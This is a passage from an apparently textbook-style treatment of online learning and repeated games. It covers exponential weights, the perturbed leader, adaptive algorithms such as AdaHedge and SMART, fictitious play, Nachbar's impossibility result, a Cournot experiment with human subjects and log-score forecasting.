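The bound for exponential weights holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the learning rate and every past action. The learner's probabilities depend only on past payoffs, which the opponent chose, so the opponent can compute them exactly, though it can't see the current draw. The proof bounds the gap between OPT and the sum of the expected payoffs m_t on every sequence of payoffs, including one the opponent builds round by round.

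Actual earnings can fall below the sum of the m_t through bad luck. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which applies even when the opponent reacts to earlier draws, the shortfall exceeds √(T ln(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, the bound is 152 points, so regret stays below about 211, or only 0.02 per round, with 99% probability. Hutter and Poland derive a similar extra term for the perturbed leader, which grows with the square root of the learner's expected losses.

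The perturbed leader has this protection only if it draws new bonuses in every round. A single draw is enough when payoffs are fixed in advance, because each round's expected payoff depends only on the distribution of the bonuses. But a single draw can be almost as bad as no noise against an adaptive adversary.

Suppose the learner draws its bonuses only once, and action 1's bonus is 80.3 larger than action 2's. It will then play action 1 until action 2's real total is more than 80.3 points ahead. The opponent does not know this number. It gives both actions 0 in round 1, sees the learner play action 1, and from then on gives 1 to action 2 and 0 to action 1. The learner earns nothing until round 83, when action 2 leads by 81 and the learner switches to it, earning 1 point. The opponent now knows that the learner plays action 1 when action 2 leads by 80 and action 2 when it leads by 81. It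 brings the lead back to 80 in two rounds, then moves it between 80 and 81 by always giving 1 to the action the learner won't play. Over 10,000 rounds the learner earns 1 point and action 2 earns 5,040, so regret is 5,039.

If the learner draws new bonuses every round, the 80.3 no longer applies by the time the opponent has worked it out. Hutter and Poland prove that an adaptive adversary then gains nothing from seeing the learner's past actions. In the last round, the new bonuses are independent of everything before, so the opponent's best choice depends on the payoffs so far and not on the learner's past actions. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. The argument requires full feedback, because under bandit feedback the learner's past actions affect its later choices and the opponent can exploit that.

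### When the opponent sees the current draw

The proofs also require that a round's payoffs do not depend on that round's draw. An opponent who knows the draw can hold the learner to 0, as with any deterministic rule. Most software computes "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, by a fixed formula. An opponent with the seed and the program can therefore compute every future draw without watching the learner, which makes the algorithm deterministic for that opponent.

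The possible damage from a leak grows in proportion to the number of draws the opponent sees, because the learner's payoff in each such round is at most one point below its expected payoff. If the opponent sees 100 of the 10,000 draws, the bound on the expected regret of exponential weights therefore rises from 59 to 159.

Pokutta and Xu (2017), in *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited*, call such opponents anticipatory and argue that researchers often overlook them. Their example is a published method for robust optimization, the search for a decision that does well in its worst scenario. One player draws scenarios with the perturbed leader, the other sees each scenario and picks the best decision for it, and the method averages these decisions. Because the second player sees the draw, the first player's regret guarantee fails. In their counterexample, each chosen decision scores at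 least 1 in the scenario it was chosen for. The average of these decisions scores −1/5 or less in its worst scenario, although another available decision scores exactly 0 in every scenario.

When actions can be divided, a learner can avoid the problem by splitting its choice in proportion to the weights instead of drawing one action at random. An investor who divides the money among stocks this way earns the weighted average of the payoffs, m_t, with certainty, and the bound of 59 holds even against someone who sees the whole portfolio in advance. Pokutta and Xu make the same point about exponential weights that output the weighted average of the experts' predictions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for deterministic rules, because an opponent can't give 0 to what the learner holds and 1 to everything else if the learner holds a little of everything. When actions can't be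 divided, as when a goalkeeper must dive left or right, the learner still depends on a secret draw.

### The price of robustness on easy data

Follow-the-leader does well when the lead rarely changes. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of times an action loses the lead, counting round 1 as one. With independent draws and one action that is better on average, this number stays finite. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which uses follow-the-leader and exponential weights to combine macroeconomic forecasting models, likewise concludes that follow-the-leader works well when the lead seldom changes and the range of losses is small.

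Exponential weights with a learning rate tuned to the length of the game can't take full advantage of such data. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that its regret grows in proportion to √(T ln K) even if one action always yields 1 and all others always yield 0. With two actions, the regret on that sequence is about 30 over 10,000 rounds and about 300 over a million, while follow-the-leader loses at most one point, in round 1. Over 10,000 rounds, exponential weights therefore does about 30 points worse than follow-the-leader here, but almost 5,000 points better on the alternating sequence. A learner who faces no opponent incurs the extra regret for protection it doesn't need.

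The falling rate, η_t = 2√(ln K / t), removes most of the loss, leaving about 1.1 points in total on the same sequence, however long the game. It starts high, so the learner quickly commits to a clear leader, whereas a fixed rate is as low in round 2 as in round 9,000. The falling rate then shrinks like 1/√t, but the leader's advantage grows like t, so their product, which determines the probabilities, keeps growing.

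Mourtada and Gaïffas extend this to random payoffs. If payoffs are independent across rounds, there are at least three actions, and the best action's average payoff exceeds every other's by at least Δ, then the expected shortfall against that action is at most (4 ln K + 25)/Δ for every T. No algorithm can achieve a better order than (ln K)/Δ. For ten actions and Δ = 0.1, the bound is 342 points, which is weaker than the general bound of √(T ln K) until about 50,000 rounds. The algorithm does better than this bound suggests in their simulations. With ten actions that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 (one action), 0.6 (two) and 0.5 (seven), its average regret over 50 trials levelled off close to follow-the-leader's, while the fixed rate had much larger regret.

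In another of their simulations, two actions alternate for the first 79 rounds, as in follow-the-leader's worst case, and then one of them wins every round. The falling rate does well in both phases, whereas follow-the-leader loses heavily in the alternating phase and the fixed rate loses an amount of order √T in the steady phase.

The falling-rate algorithm still does poorly when one action is better by a small but constant margin. Suppose action 1 yields 0.51 in every round and action 2 yields 0.50. Follow-the-leader finds the better action after one round and loses at most 0.01 in total. The falling-rate algorithm responds only to the size of the lead, which grows by 0.01 per round, and loses about 25 over 10,000 rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that its long-run regret on random payoffs always depends on the gap Δ in this way, and that algorithms that also track how much the payoffs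 fluctuate can do far better.

### Algorithms for easy and hard sequences

One such algorithm is AdaHedge, from de Rooij and colleagues. The proof for exponential weights allows for an overreaction cost of η/8 in each round, but the actual cost is often smaller, and it is zero when all the weight is on one action. AdaHedge measures the actual cost in each round and sets its rate to ln K divided by the sum of these costs so far. The sum starts at zero and the rate at infinity, so AdaHedge begins as follow-the-leader and becomes more cautious only when the data give it reason to. Its regret is at most

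$$2\sqrt{\frac{G(T-G)}{T}\ln K} + \frac{16}{3}\ln K + 2,$$

where G is the best action's total payoff. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 89 points if the best action earns 5,000, but only 22 if it earns 9,900.

AdaHedge can also lower its learning rate too far. Suppose action 2 wins the first two rounds and the actions then take turns winning, starting with action 1. Action 2 is always one or two points ahead, so follow-the-leader keeps choosing it and has a regret of at most 1. AdaHedge spreads its weight in the early rounds and lowers its rate in response to the resulting extra loss. The lower rate spreads the weight further, which increases the extra loss in later rounds and lowers the rate again. Its regret is close to the worst-case bound.

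De Rooij and colleagues therefore built FlipFlop, which switches between following the leader and AdaHedge. It keeps a running total of the excess loss from each mode and switches when the current mode's total grows too large relative to the other's. Its regret is at most a constant factor times the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and AdaHedge's guarantee. Treating the two algorithms as experts and choosing between them with exponential weights would be simpler, but it doesn't work because the choice can add regret on the order of √T, far more than follow-the-leader's entire regret on easy data.

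A later algorithm, SMART, starts by following the leader and may switch once to an algorithm with a worst-case guarantee. Its regret is at most 1.58 times the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and that guarantee. *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* (Yu, 2024) gets this bound by reducing the problem to ski rental, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. Renting corresponds to following the leader, and buying corresponds to switching. A skier who buys once the rent paid equals the purchase price never spends more than twice the minimum, and a random buying date lowers the expected factor to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

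For two actions and 10,000 rounds, with exponential weights as the fallback, the limit on regret is about 8 points on a sequence where follow-the-leader's regret is 5, and about 93 where it is 5,000. Yu also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.43 on every sequence.

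## Belief-based players in repeated games

When a belief-based learner's payoffs depend on another player's moves, it needs a belief about how that player will move. The best-known belief-based rule is fictitious play, in which the learner best-responds to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past moves. Brown introduced it in 1951 as a way to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

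In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The learner earns 1 if the faces match and 0 if they differ, and the opponent earns the reverse. Suppose the learner uses fictitious play and shows heads whenever the opponent has shown heads and tails equally often. An opponent who knows this can repeat the learner's calculation before each round and show the other face, so the learner earns 0 every time.

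| Round | Heads and tails shown by the opponent so far | Learner shows | Learner's estimated chance of winning | Opponent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | heads | no data | tails |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | tails | 1 | heads |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | heads | 1/2 | tails |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | tails | 2/3 | heads |
| 5 | 2 and 2 | heads | 1/2 | tails |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | tails | 3/5 | heads |

The learner always believes it has at least an even chance of winning the next round, yet it never wins one. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent who can't see the toss before moving. Keeping the learner's starting counts secret protects it only briefly, because the opponent can work them out by watching when the learner switches actions. The same is true of random noise that the learner draws only once.

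The learner does much better against an opponent who also uses fictitious play. If both show heads when their counts are level, the learner wins four of the first ten rounds and half in the long run. Robinson (1951) proved that when one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of both players' moves approach the set of equilibria. Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997), in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, showed that the average payoffs approach their equilibrium values.

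The frequencies may still never settle. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a third option that gives the learner 1/4 whether it shows heads or tails. Showing heads with any fixed probability from 1/4 to 3/4 is then optimal for the learner. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in games like this, a fictitious player who starts without prior counts never settles on one frequency, however it breaks ties.

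### Universal consistency

Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, call a rule universally consistent if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as if the player had known the opponent's overall frequencies of play in advance. This must hold against every opponent strategy, including those that depend on the player's past actions. The best response to the overall frequencies is the best fixed action in hindsight, so universal consistency and no regret are the same property. Fudenberg and Levine credit the first such rules to Blackwell (1956) and Hannan (1957).

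Every universally consistent rule must sometimes randomize. Otherwise an opponent could compute its moves, as in the table above, and hold its payoff to zero. Fudenberg and Levine also relate this to the minimax theorem. In a game such as matching pennies, a player can guarantee the equilibrium payoff only by randomizing.

The rule need not randomize much when the evidence is clear. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, proposed a smooth version of fictitious play that moves gradually from one action to another. Let γ be the observed frequencies of the opponent's moves and u(a, γ) the expected payoff of action a against them. An ordinary fictitious player maximizes this payoff. A smooth one chooses probabilities α(a) to maximize

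$$\sum_a \alpha(a)\,u(a,\gamma) - \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_a \alpha(a)\ln\alpha(a).$$

The second term is a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, and a larger κ makes the bonus smaller. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so u(a, γ) − (ln α(a) + 1)/κ has the same value for every action. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{e^{\kappa u(a,\gamma)}}{\sum_b e^{\kappa u(b,\gamma)}}.$$

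This is the formula for exponential weights, with average payoffs instead of totals, so the learning rate after n rounds is κ/n.

With κ = 40, the smooth player starts out almost as predictable as the ordinary one. If tails is ahead by one after nine rounds, the smooth player shows tails with probability 98.8%. With the same lead, the probability falls to 60% after 99 rounds and 50.1% after 9,999. The smooth player wins about 4,965 of 10,000 rounds in expectation against an opponent who always shows the face the player is less likely to show, while ordinary fictitious play wins none.

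With κ fixed, the rule is only approximately consistent. Suppose the opponent shows heads at random in 51% of rounds. In the long run, the smooth player shows heads with a probability of only 69% and loses 0.0062 per round compared with always showing heads. That adds up to 62 points over 10,000 rounds, and the total keeps growing. A larger κ reduces the long-run loss but makes the player react more sharply in the early rounds. Letting κ grow over time removes the problem. The exponential weights learning rate that shrinks like 1/√n corresponds to a κ that grows like √n.

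### Keeping a prior and insuring it

Universal consistency only compares the player with the best fixed action, so it allows a player to miss simple patterns such as alternation. Fudenberg and Levine therefore sort past rounds into categories and run smooth fictitious play within each one. If the category is the opponent's previous move, the player soon wins almost every round against an opponent who alternates, just as the Bayesian with separate records for each previous winner did. The player must assign each round's category before seeing its outcome. The number of categories must also grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because otherwise every round could have its own category and the player would never learn.

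Fudenberg and Levine also use this extension to show that, for any deterministic rule and any ε > 0, there is a smooth rule with categories whose expected payoff is at most ε lower than that of the deterministic rule. This holds whatever the opponent does and for any weighting of the rounds in which later rounds count for less.

One example is a player who best-responds to the opponent's previous move. This works well in a three-player version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If everyone uses fictitious play, smooth or not, each player shows the same face for long stretches, and the others are slow to notice each change. A player who responds to the previous move adapts one round after each change and earns much more. But the same rule loses every round after the first against an opponent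 who alternates.

The smooth version uses the opponent's previous move as the category and starts with a strong prior that the opponent will repeat it. Because of this prior, it behaves just like the original rule at first. If the opponent alternates, the data eventually outweigh the prior, and the player starts to win. The randomized rule limits the player's losses if the prior is wrong.

### When ordinary fictitious play is enough

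A fictitious player estimates its payoff in the next round as the average that its chosen action would have earned so far. That action has the highest such average, so the estimate minus the player's actual average is its regret per round. Monderer and colleagues prove that this difference is never negative. They call the result the Rosy Theorem because fictitious players always expect at least as much as they have earned on average. The theorem holds because the total of the chosen action rises each round by what the player earns, so the highest total rises by at least that much.

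The gap disappears if the player switches actions rarely enough, because the regret of follow-the-leader is at most one point per change of leader. Monderer and colleagues, and independently Fudenberg and Levine, proved that fictitious play is consistent whenever the share of rounds with a switch goes to zero. The play in the matching pennies table doesn't meet this condition, because the player switches every round.

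Shapley's game meets this condition, although play never settles. In one version, each player has three actions. If they choose the same action, both earn 0. Otherwise one earns 1 and the other 1/2, depending on the pair of actions. In equilibrium both players choose at random, pick the same action in a third of rounds, and earn 1/2 each on average. Two players who use fictitious play and start with different actions cycle through pairs of different actions, never choosing the same one. Each stage of the cycle lasts longer than the one before, so switches become rare and regret per round goes to zero. Together the players earn 1.5 per round, compared with 1 in equilibrium.

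Frequent switching can leave players with nothing even when neither is hostile. In another example from Monderer and colleagues, two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. They start with different actions. Each then best-responds to the other's past play, so they swap actions and mismatch again, and if they break ties unluckily this continues forever. In the long run, each expects to earn about 1/2 per round but earns 0. This failure depends on exact ties, and almost any starting beliefs that give weight to both actions prevent it, but such beliefs do not protect a player against an opponent who computes the player's next move.

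### People against a best-responding program

Such an opponent needs to know the learner's rule. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people can exploit a rule that nobody has explained to them. Their subjects played 40 rounds of a Cournot duopoly, a market in which two firms choose quantities at the same time. The price was 109 minus the total quantity, but never below 0, and each unit cost 1 to produce. Payoffs were profits in points.

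If one firm produces q, the other's best response is (108 − q)/2. In equilibrium both firms produce 36 and earn 1,296 per round. A Stackelberg leader, a firm that can commit to its quantity first, does best by producing 54. The follower responds with 27, and the leader earns 1,458 while the follower earns 729.

The other firm was always a program. The subjects knew this, but not which of five rules it followed. One rule best-responded to the subject's quantity in the previous round, as if the subject would repeat it, and another was fictitious play. The other three didn't involve beliefs. One copied the more profitable of the previous round's two quantities, one adjusted by trial and error, and one used a form of reinforcement learning that drew quantities at random and favored those that had earned more. The researchers added noise to every rule except reinforcement learning, which was already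 random. The experiment had 681 participants, mostly on the internet, where the only reward was a place on a public high-score list. Fifty played in a laboratory and earned about 10 euros each.

Internet subjects produced 52.0 units on average against the best-responding program, which produced 27.8, close to the quantities of a Stackelberg leader and follower. In the laboratory, the averages were 48.7 and 29.3. Against this program, 19% of first-time players and 32% of repeat players produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

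One subject found a better plan than leading, a repeating cycle of about 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Without noise, the cycle gives these results:

| Subject's quantity | Program's quantity | Subject's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |
| Average | | 1,520 | 421 |

Flooding the market with 108 units costs the subject a little and drives the program out of the market for a round. The subject then makes large profits while the program returns in steps. The subject's average profit of 1,520 is more than a Stackelberg leader earns and only two points below the average from the best possible cycle, 108, 68, 54 and 41. The subject played this program three times and commented first "tried to trick him" and then "tricked him". Another subject, who produced 55 in all 40 rounds, ranked slightly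 higher, but only because the noise was favorable.

Players earned more by influencing the program than by predicting it. Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who knew the program's next quantity exactly, including the noise, and best-responded to it without regard for later rounds. Repeat players had none of this information, yet they earned more than the simulated player against the best-responding program.

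The program has linear regret against the cycle. Always producing 26 units would have earned it about 513 per round instead of 421. Against a leader who always produces 54 units, the program has almost no regret, because 27 is the best response in every round. It still earns only 729 instead of the equilibrium profit of 1,296, so low regret doesn't protect a learner from an opponent who steers it.

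Fictitious play was harder to exploit, because one unusual round hardly changes a long average. Subjects needed patience to push it into the follower's role. Its profits settled above 1,000 per round, the highest of any program.

Randomizing didn't protect the reinforcement learner. Nine of the ten highest-scoring subjects played against it, and the best of them averaged 2,117 per round because the program happened to settle on about 10 units, when its best response would have been roughly 30. On average, though, subjects earned less against this program than against the best-responding one.

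Only the imitating program did better than its human opponents. It copied the more profitable firm, which drove both quantities up, and first-time players earned less than half as much against it as they did against the two belief-based programs. The experiment shows that people can discover and exploit a simple belief-based rule within 40 rounds. It is weaker evidence of how they would play for money, since most subjects competed only for rank, and those in the laboratory played less aggressively.

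### Beliefs about whole strategies

The best-responding program's beliefs did not allow for an opponent that follows a cycle. A Bayesian can hold beliefs about whole strategies instead of single moves. A strategy for a repeated game specifies the next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. "Always heads", "copy the opponent's last move" and "toss a coin every round" are all strategies. The Bayesian starts with a prior over the opponent's strategies, updates it by Bayes's rule after each round, and plays the strategy with the highest expected total payoff, discounting later rounds. Unlike fictitious play, it can account for how the opponent will react.

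Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that belief-based players can learn to predict each other. In the simplest version of the theorem, two players repeat a game forever. Each knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the opponent's, and best-responds to its beliefs. Each player's beliefs must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually plays. Both players then eventually predict the future course of the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

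A bound like the earlier one on a Bayesian's losses also applies to its forecasts. If the opponent's strategy is deterministic and the player's prior gives it a probability of 1%, the probability the player assigns to the opponent's whole sequence of moves can never fall below 1%. Each round in which the player gives the actual move less than 90% multiplies that probability by less than 0.9, so there can be at most 43 such rounds. If the opponent randomizes, accurate prediction means knowing the probabilities of its moves, not the result of each draw.

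Once both players forecast accurately, each best-responds to something close to what the other actually does, so play comes to resemble an equilibrium. Each may still be wrong about what the other would do in situations that never arise. A repeated game can also have many equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach.

The general version of the theorem replaces the grain of truth with a weaker condition, that any event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies must also have positive probability under their beliefs. This includes events that depend on the whole infinite game. The counting Bayesian fails even this condition against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. The long-run frequency of heads is almost surely exactly one half, but a prior spread smoothly over all possible frequencies gives zero probability to any single one. The Bayesian's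 forecasts still approach 50%, so the condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

The opponent in the matching pennies table falls outside the beliefs of the fictitious player it defeats. As with the sequences built to defeat a Bayesian, a richer prior doesn't solve this. A deterministic Bayesian whose prior gave positive probability to "compute what this Bayesian will show, and show the other face" would learn to predict this opponent and start winning. But the opponent wins every round by construction, so no best-responding Bayesian can have such a prior.

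### Nachbar's evil twin

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) considers the set of strategies that each of two players thinks the other might use. He shows that, for a large class of games, the two sets can't be learnable, consistent, cautious and symmetric all at once.

Learnability means that if the opponent uses any strategy in the set, the player's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds. Consistency means that each player has an exact or approximate best response inside the set that the opponent considers possible. Without consistency, players who optimize play strategies that their opponents have ruled out.

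Caution means that a player who considers a strategy possible also considers trivial variations of it possible, such as the same strategy with heads and tails exchanged. Symmetry means that if one player thinks the other might use some method of choosing moves, the other thinks the first might use it too.

In matching pennies the proof for deterministic strategies goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the learner uses a deterministic strategy S that the opponent considers possible.
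2. Let S′ be the strategy that runs the same calculation as S and then shows the face that beats it. Nachbar calls S′ an evil twin of S. It wins every round against S and needs hardly any more memory or computing power.
3. By caution and symmetry, the learner considers S′ possible for the opponent.
4. By learnability, if the opponent uses S′, the learner's forecasts become accurate. The learner then expects to lose almost every round if it continues with S.
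5. The learner could expect to win at least half the rounds by tossing a coin, so S is not a best response to its own beliefs.
6. This holds for every deterministic S that the opponent considers possible. The learner's best response therefore lies outside the opponent's set, and by the same argument the opponent's best response lies outside the learner's.

The argument also covers randomized strategies. A player is willing to randomize between two actions only if it expects them to do equally well, so a deterministic strategy that always picks one of them is also a best response. The caution condition ensures that the set contains such a deterministic strategy, and its evil twin defeats it. Nachbar extends the proof to players who only approximately maximize their payoffs.

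In fictitious play, to take a simple example, each player believes that the other draws its moves independently with fixed probabilities, and can learn any such probabilities. But the best response to this belief depends on the history, so neither player behaves in a way the other thinks possible. Nachbar remarks that each player acts as if certain of being the more sophisticated of the two.

More sophisticated beliefs have the same flaw. Suppose each player believes the other's strategy is a computer program and gives every program positive probability. These beliefs are learnable, and they are cautious and symmetric because swapping a program's outputs gives another program. So no computer program can play a best response to these beliefs in matching pennies, or even come arbitrarily close to one.

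A player can use an evil twin of an opponent's strategy without meaning harm. Nachbar gives a game in which both players earn 1 if they choose different actions and lose 1 if they choose the same one. In this game, an exact copy of a deterministic strategy is an evil twin of it, because two players who follow the same deterministic rule always choose the same action, although both would gain by choosing differently.

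### What the theorems assume

The two results are compatible. Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem assumes that beliefs cover the opponent's actual strategy, while Nachbar shows how hard it is to choose such beliefs before knowing what the opponent will play. For instance, if both players in matching pennies are certain that the other tosses a fair coin, every strategy is a best response, so both can toss coins. If they do, their beliefs are correct and the convergence theorem applies. But these beliefs violate the caution condition, because a cautious player who allows for a coin would also allow for "always heads". Nachbar concludes that beliefs can be both learnable and consistent only if they already contain a kind of equilibrium assumption.

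His theorem also needs conditions on the game. It holds for players who care little about the future if neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. For players of any patience, he assumes that the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed action is strictly less than what it could earn by best-responding to the opponent's most damaging mixture of actions. In matching pennies, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. Rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games also satisfy this assumption.

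The prisoner's dilemma is an exception when the players are impatient. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns more in the current round. An impatient player's best response is to defect every time, whatever it believes, and the opponent can easily consider this strategy possible.

Inconsistent beliefs don't always lead to bad results. Two fictitious players in matching pennies have wrong beliefs about each other, but each still wins half the rounds in the long run. However, *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) shows that in some very simple games of incomplete information, the players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

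Randomized rules can reach equilibrium without such beliefs. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, cites Hart and Mas-Colell's results that no deterministic rule ignoring the opponent's payoffs leads to equilibrium in every game, but some randomized ones do. Schipper then asks why a player would adopt one, and proves that a player whose opponent uses such a rule does better on average over all games by steering the opponent than by also using the rule.

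## Probability forecasts under log score and calibration

A player in matching pennies must choose heads or tails, however unsure it is, whereas a weather forecaster can announce a 32% chance of rain and be scored on the probability it gave to what happened. This difference is enough to give a deterministic Bayesian a worst-case guarantee.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −0.69, 10% scores −2.30, and 0% scores minus infinity. Payoffs are therefore zero or negative, and higher is better.

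### Mixing forecasters by Bayes's rule

Suppose N forecasters each announce a probability of rain every day. The learner starts by giving each forecaster a weight of 1/N, and each day it announces the weighted average of their forecasts. After each outcome, it multiplies every forecaster's weight by the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

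Let P_i,t be the product of the probabilities that forecaster i gave to the first t outcomes, so that its total score is ln P_i,t. The learner's weights are proportional to these products. The probability it gives to the outcome of round t is therefore the sum of the products after the round divided by their sum before it. If P is the product of the learner's own probabilities over T rounds, almost everything cancels:

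$$\begin{aligned} P &= \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\sum_i P_{i,t}}{\sum_i P_{i,t-1}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_{i,T} \\ &\ge \frac{1}{N}\max_i P_{i,T}, \\ \ln P &\ge \max_i \ln P_{i,T} - \ln N. \end{aligned}$$

If the learner starts with equal weights on N forecasters, its total log score falls short of the best forecaster's by at most ln N on every sequence. For 100 forecasters this is about 4.6, regardless of the number of rounds. With unequal starting weights, the shortfall against a forecaster with starting weight w is at most ln(1/w).

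*Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) calls this method the Bayesian Algorithm because it is almost identical to Bayes's rule. The main difference is that the forecasters need not follow any strategy. They can be people who change their minds, so a weight need not be the probability that some hypothesis is true. The method is also exponential weights with a learning rate of 1 and scores as payoffs. The overreaction term in the earlier proof disappears here because the weights' average growth factor equals the probability the learner gave to the outcome.

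An example with two forecasters illustrates the guarantee against an opponent. One always forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the other always forecasts 20%. The opponent knows the learner's rule and makes it rain whenever the learner's forecast is below 50%.

| Round | Weight on the 80% forecaster | Learner's forecast | Weather | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | dry | 0.50 |
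| 2 | 0.2 | 32% | rain | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50% | dry | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 32% | rain | 0.32 |

The learner never assigns the actual outcome a probability above 50%. But over each pair of rounds its probabilities for the actual outcomes multiply to 0.16, and so do those of both forecasters (0.2 × 0.8). After 10,000 rounds all three have a log score of −9,163, so the learner has no regret.

The impossibility theorem for deterministic rules needs an adversary who can give 0 to the learner's action and 1 to every other action. *Freezing and Sleeping* (2010) defines the action under the log score as the probability distribution itself, and the opponent only chooses between rain and dry weather. If it rains after a forecast of 32%, a forecast of 33% would have scored only slightly more, and 31% slightly less. The opponent can't punish the mixture without also punishing the forecasters it averages.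 Randomizing would lower the learner's expected score. A learner who drew one of the two forecasters in round 2 and repeated its forecast would expect to score −1.33, while the mixture scores −1.14.

The comparison covers only the forecasters in the pool. Always announcing 50% would have scored −6,931, far better than either forecaster. Adding a third forecaster who always announces 50% raises the permitted shortfall only to ln 3, or 1.1, and ensures a score of at least −6,933 on every sequence.

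The counting Bayesian, which gives rain a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s rainy days out of n, mixes infinitely many constant forecasts under a uniform prior. It gives any particular sequence with s rainy days in T a probability of 1/((T + 1)C), where C is the number of such sequences. The best constant forecast can't give the sequence more than 1/C, because all C sequences are equally likely under any constant forecast and their total probability can't exceed 1. The learner's total log score is therefore at most ln(T + 1) worse than that of the best constant forecast, or about 9.2 over 10,000 days. The same learner lost about 5,000 points on the alternating sequence when it had to choose an action.

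### Gradient descent and curved payoffs

Deterministic rules can also succeed when the learner chooses a position on a scale. Rakhlin (2008), in *Lecture Notes on Online Learning*, gives an example in which the learner picks a number x between −1 and 1 and earns x times a slope that the opponent chooses. Converted from costs to payoffs, the slopes are −0.5, 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. Follow-the-leader jumps between −1 and 1 and loses one point in every round after the first, or 9,999 points in 10,000 rounds, while staying at 0 loses nothing.

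Online gradient descent starts at 0 and after each round moves a short step in the direction that would have raised that round's payoff. With a step of 0.01, it moves between −0.005 and 0.005 on this sequence and loses about 50 points. To bound its regret in general, compare its position x_t with any fixed position u. If s_t is the slope in round t and η is the step size, then

$$(x_{t+1}-u)^2 \le (x_t-u)^2 - 2\eta s_t(u-x_t) + \eta^2.$$

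The term s_t(u − x_t) is the regret in round t, so a learner who falls behind u also moves toward it. Summing over all rounds bounds the total regret by 1/(2η) + ηT/2. With η = 1/√T, this bound is √T, or 100 points here. Pokutta and Xu call such rules strong learners because their regret guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the current choice. Their rule of thumb is that deterministic algorithms with adversarial guarantees are strong, while algorithms that need randomness, such as the perturbed leader, are weak.

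Like the investor who splits money among several stocks, gradient descent needs no coin because it can hold the average of its options.

Follow-the-leader needs no such caution when the payoff is curved. Suppose the learner announces a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent chooses an outcome y in the same range, and the payoff is 1 − (x − y)². The best fixed forecast so far is the average of the past outcomes, and after t outcomes a new one has moved this average by only 1/t of the distance between them. The smallest total squared error that any fixed forecast could have had rises in round t by (1 − 1/t)(x_t − y_t)², while the learner's total rises by (x_t − y_t)². Follow-the-leader's regret is therefore exactly

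$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(x_t-y_t)^2}{t} \le 1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}.$$

The limit is about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds. If the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 and the learner starts at 0.5, its regret is about 3.

The log score is curved too, but it has no lower limit. After one dry day, follow-the-leader forecasts a 0% chance of rain, so its score is negative infinity if the second day is wet. The counting Bayesian avoids this by including one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day in its counts.

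The shape of the set of actions can help even when payoffs are linear. *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction* (Huang, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) considers learners who pick a point in a region with a curved boundary, such as a disc. Each round's payoff is an arrow, and the leader is the point on the rim in the direction of the average arrow. A small change in the average turns the leader slightly, whereas on a line or a square it can send the leader to a different end or corner. For a disc of radius 1 and arrows no longer than 1, the paper's bound on regret is 2(1 + ln T)/L, where L is the average arrow's shortest length over the T rounds. With L = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, that is about 41 points against any opponent who never lets the average arrow get shorter than 0.5. An opponent who drives the average close to zero can still swing the leader across the disc, and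 the bound becomes useless.

### Turning a forecast into an action

Suppose the learner in the rain table has to say "rain" or "dry" and earns 1 point when it is right. It says "rain" when its forecast is at least 50%, which is the best response to its beliefs, and it is wrong every day. Someone who always says "rain" earns 5,000 points in 10,000 days, so the learner has a regret of 5,000 points. Under the log score, the same forecasts and weather gave it no regret. Unlike the log score, this payoff jumps when the forecast crosses 50%, so the opponent only has to choose dry weather when the forecast is at least 50% and rain when it is lower.

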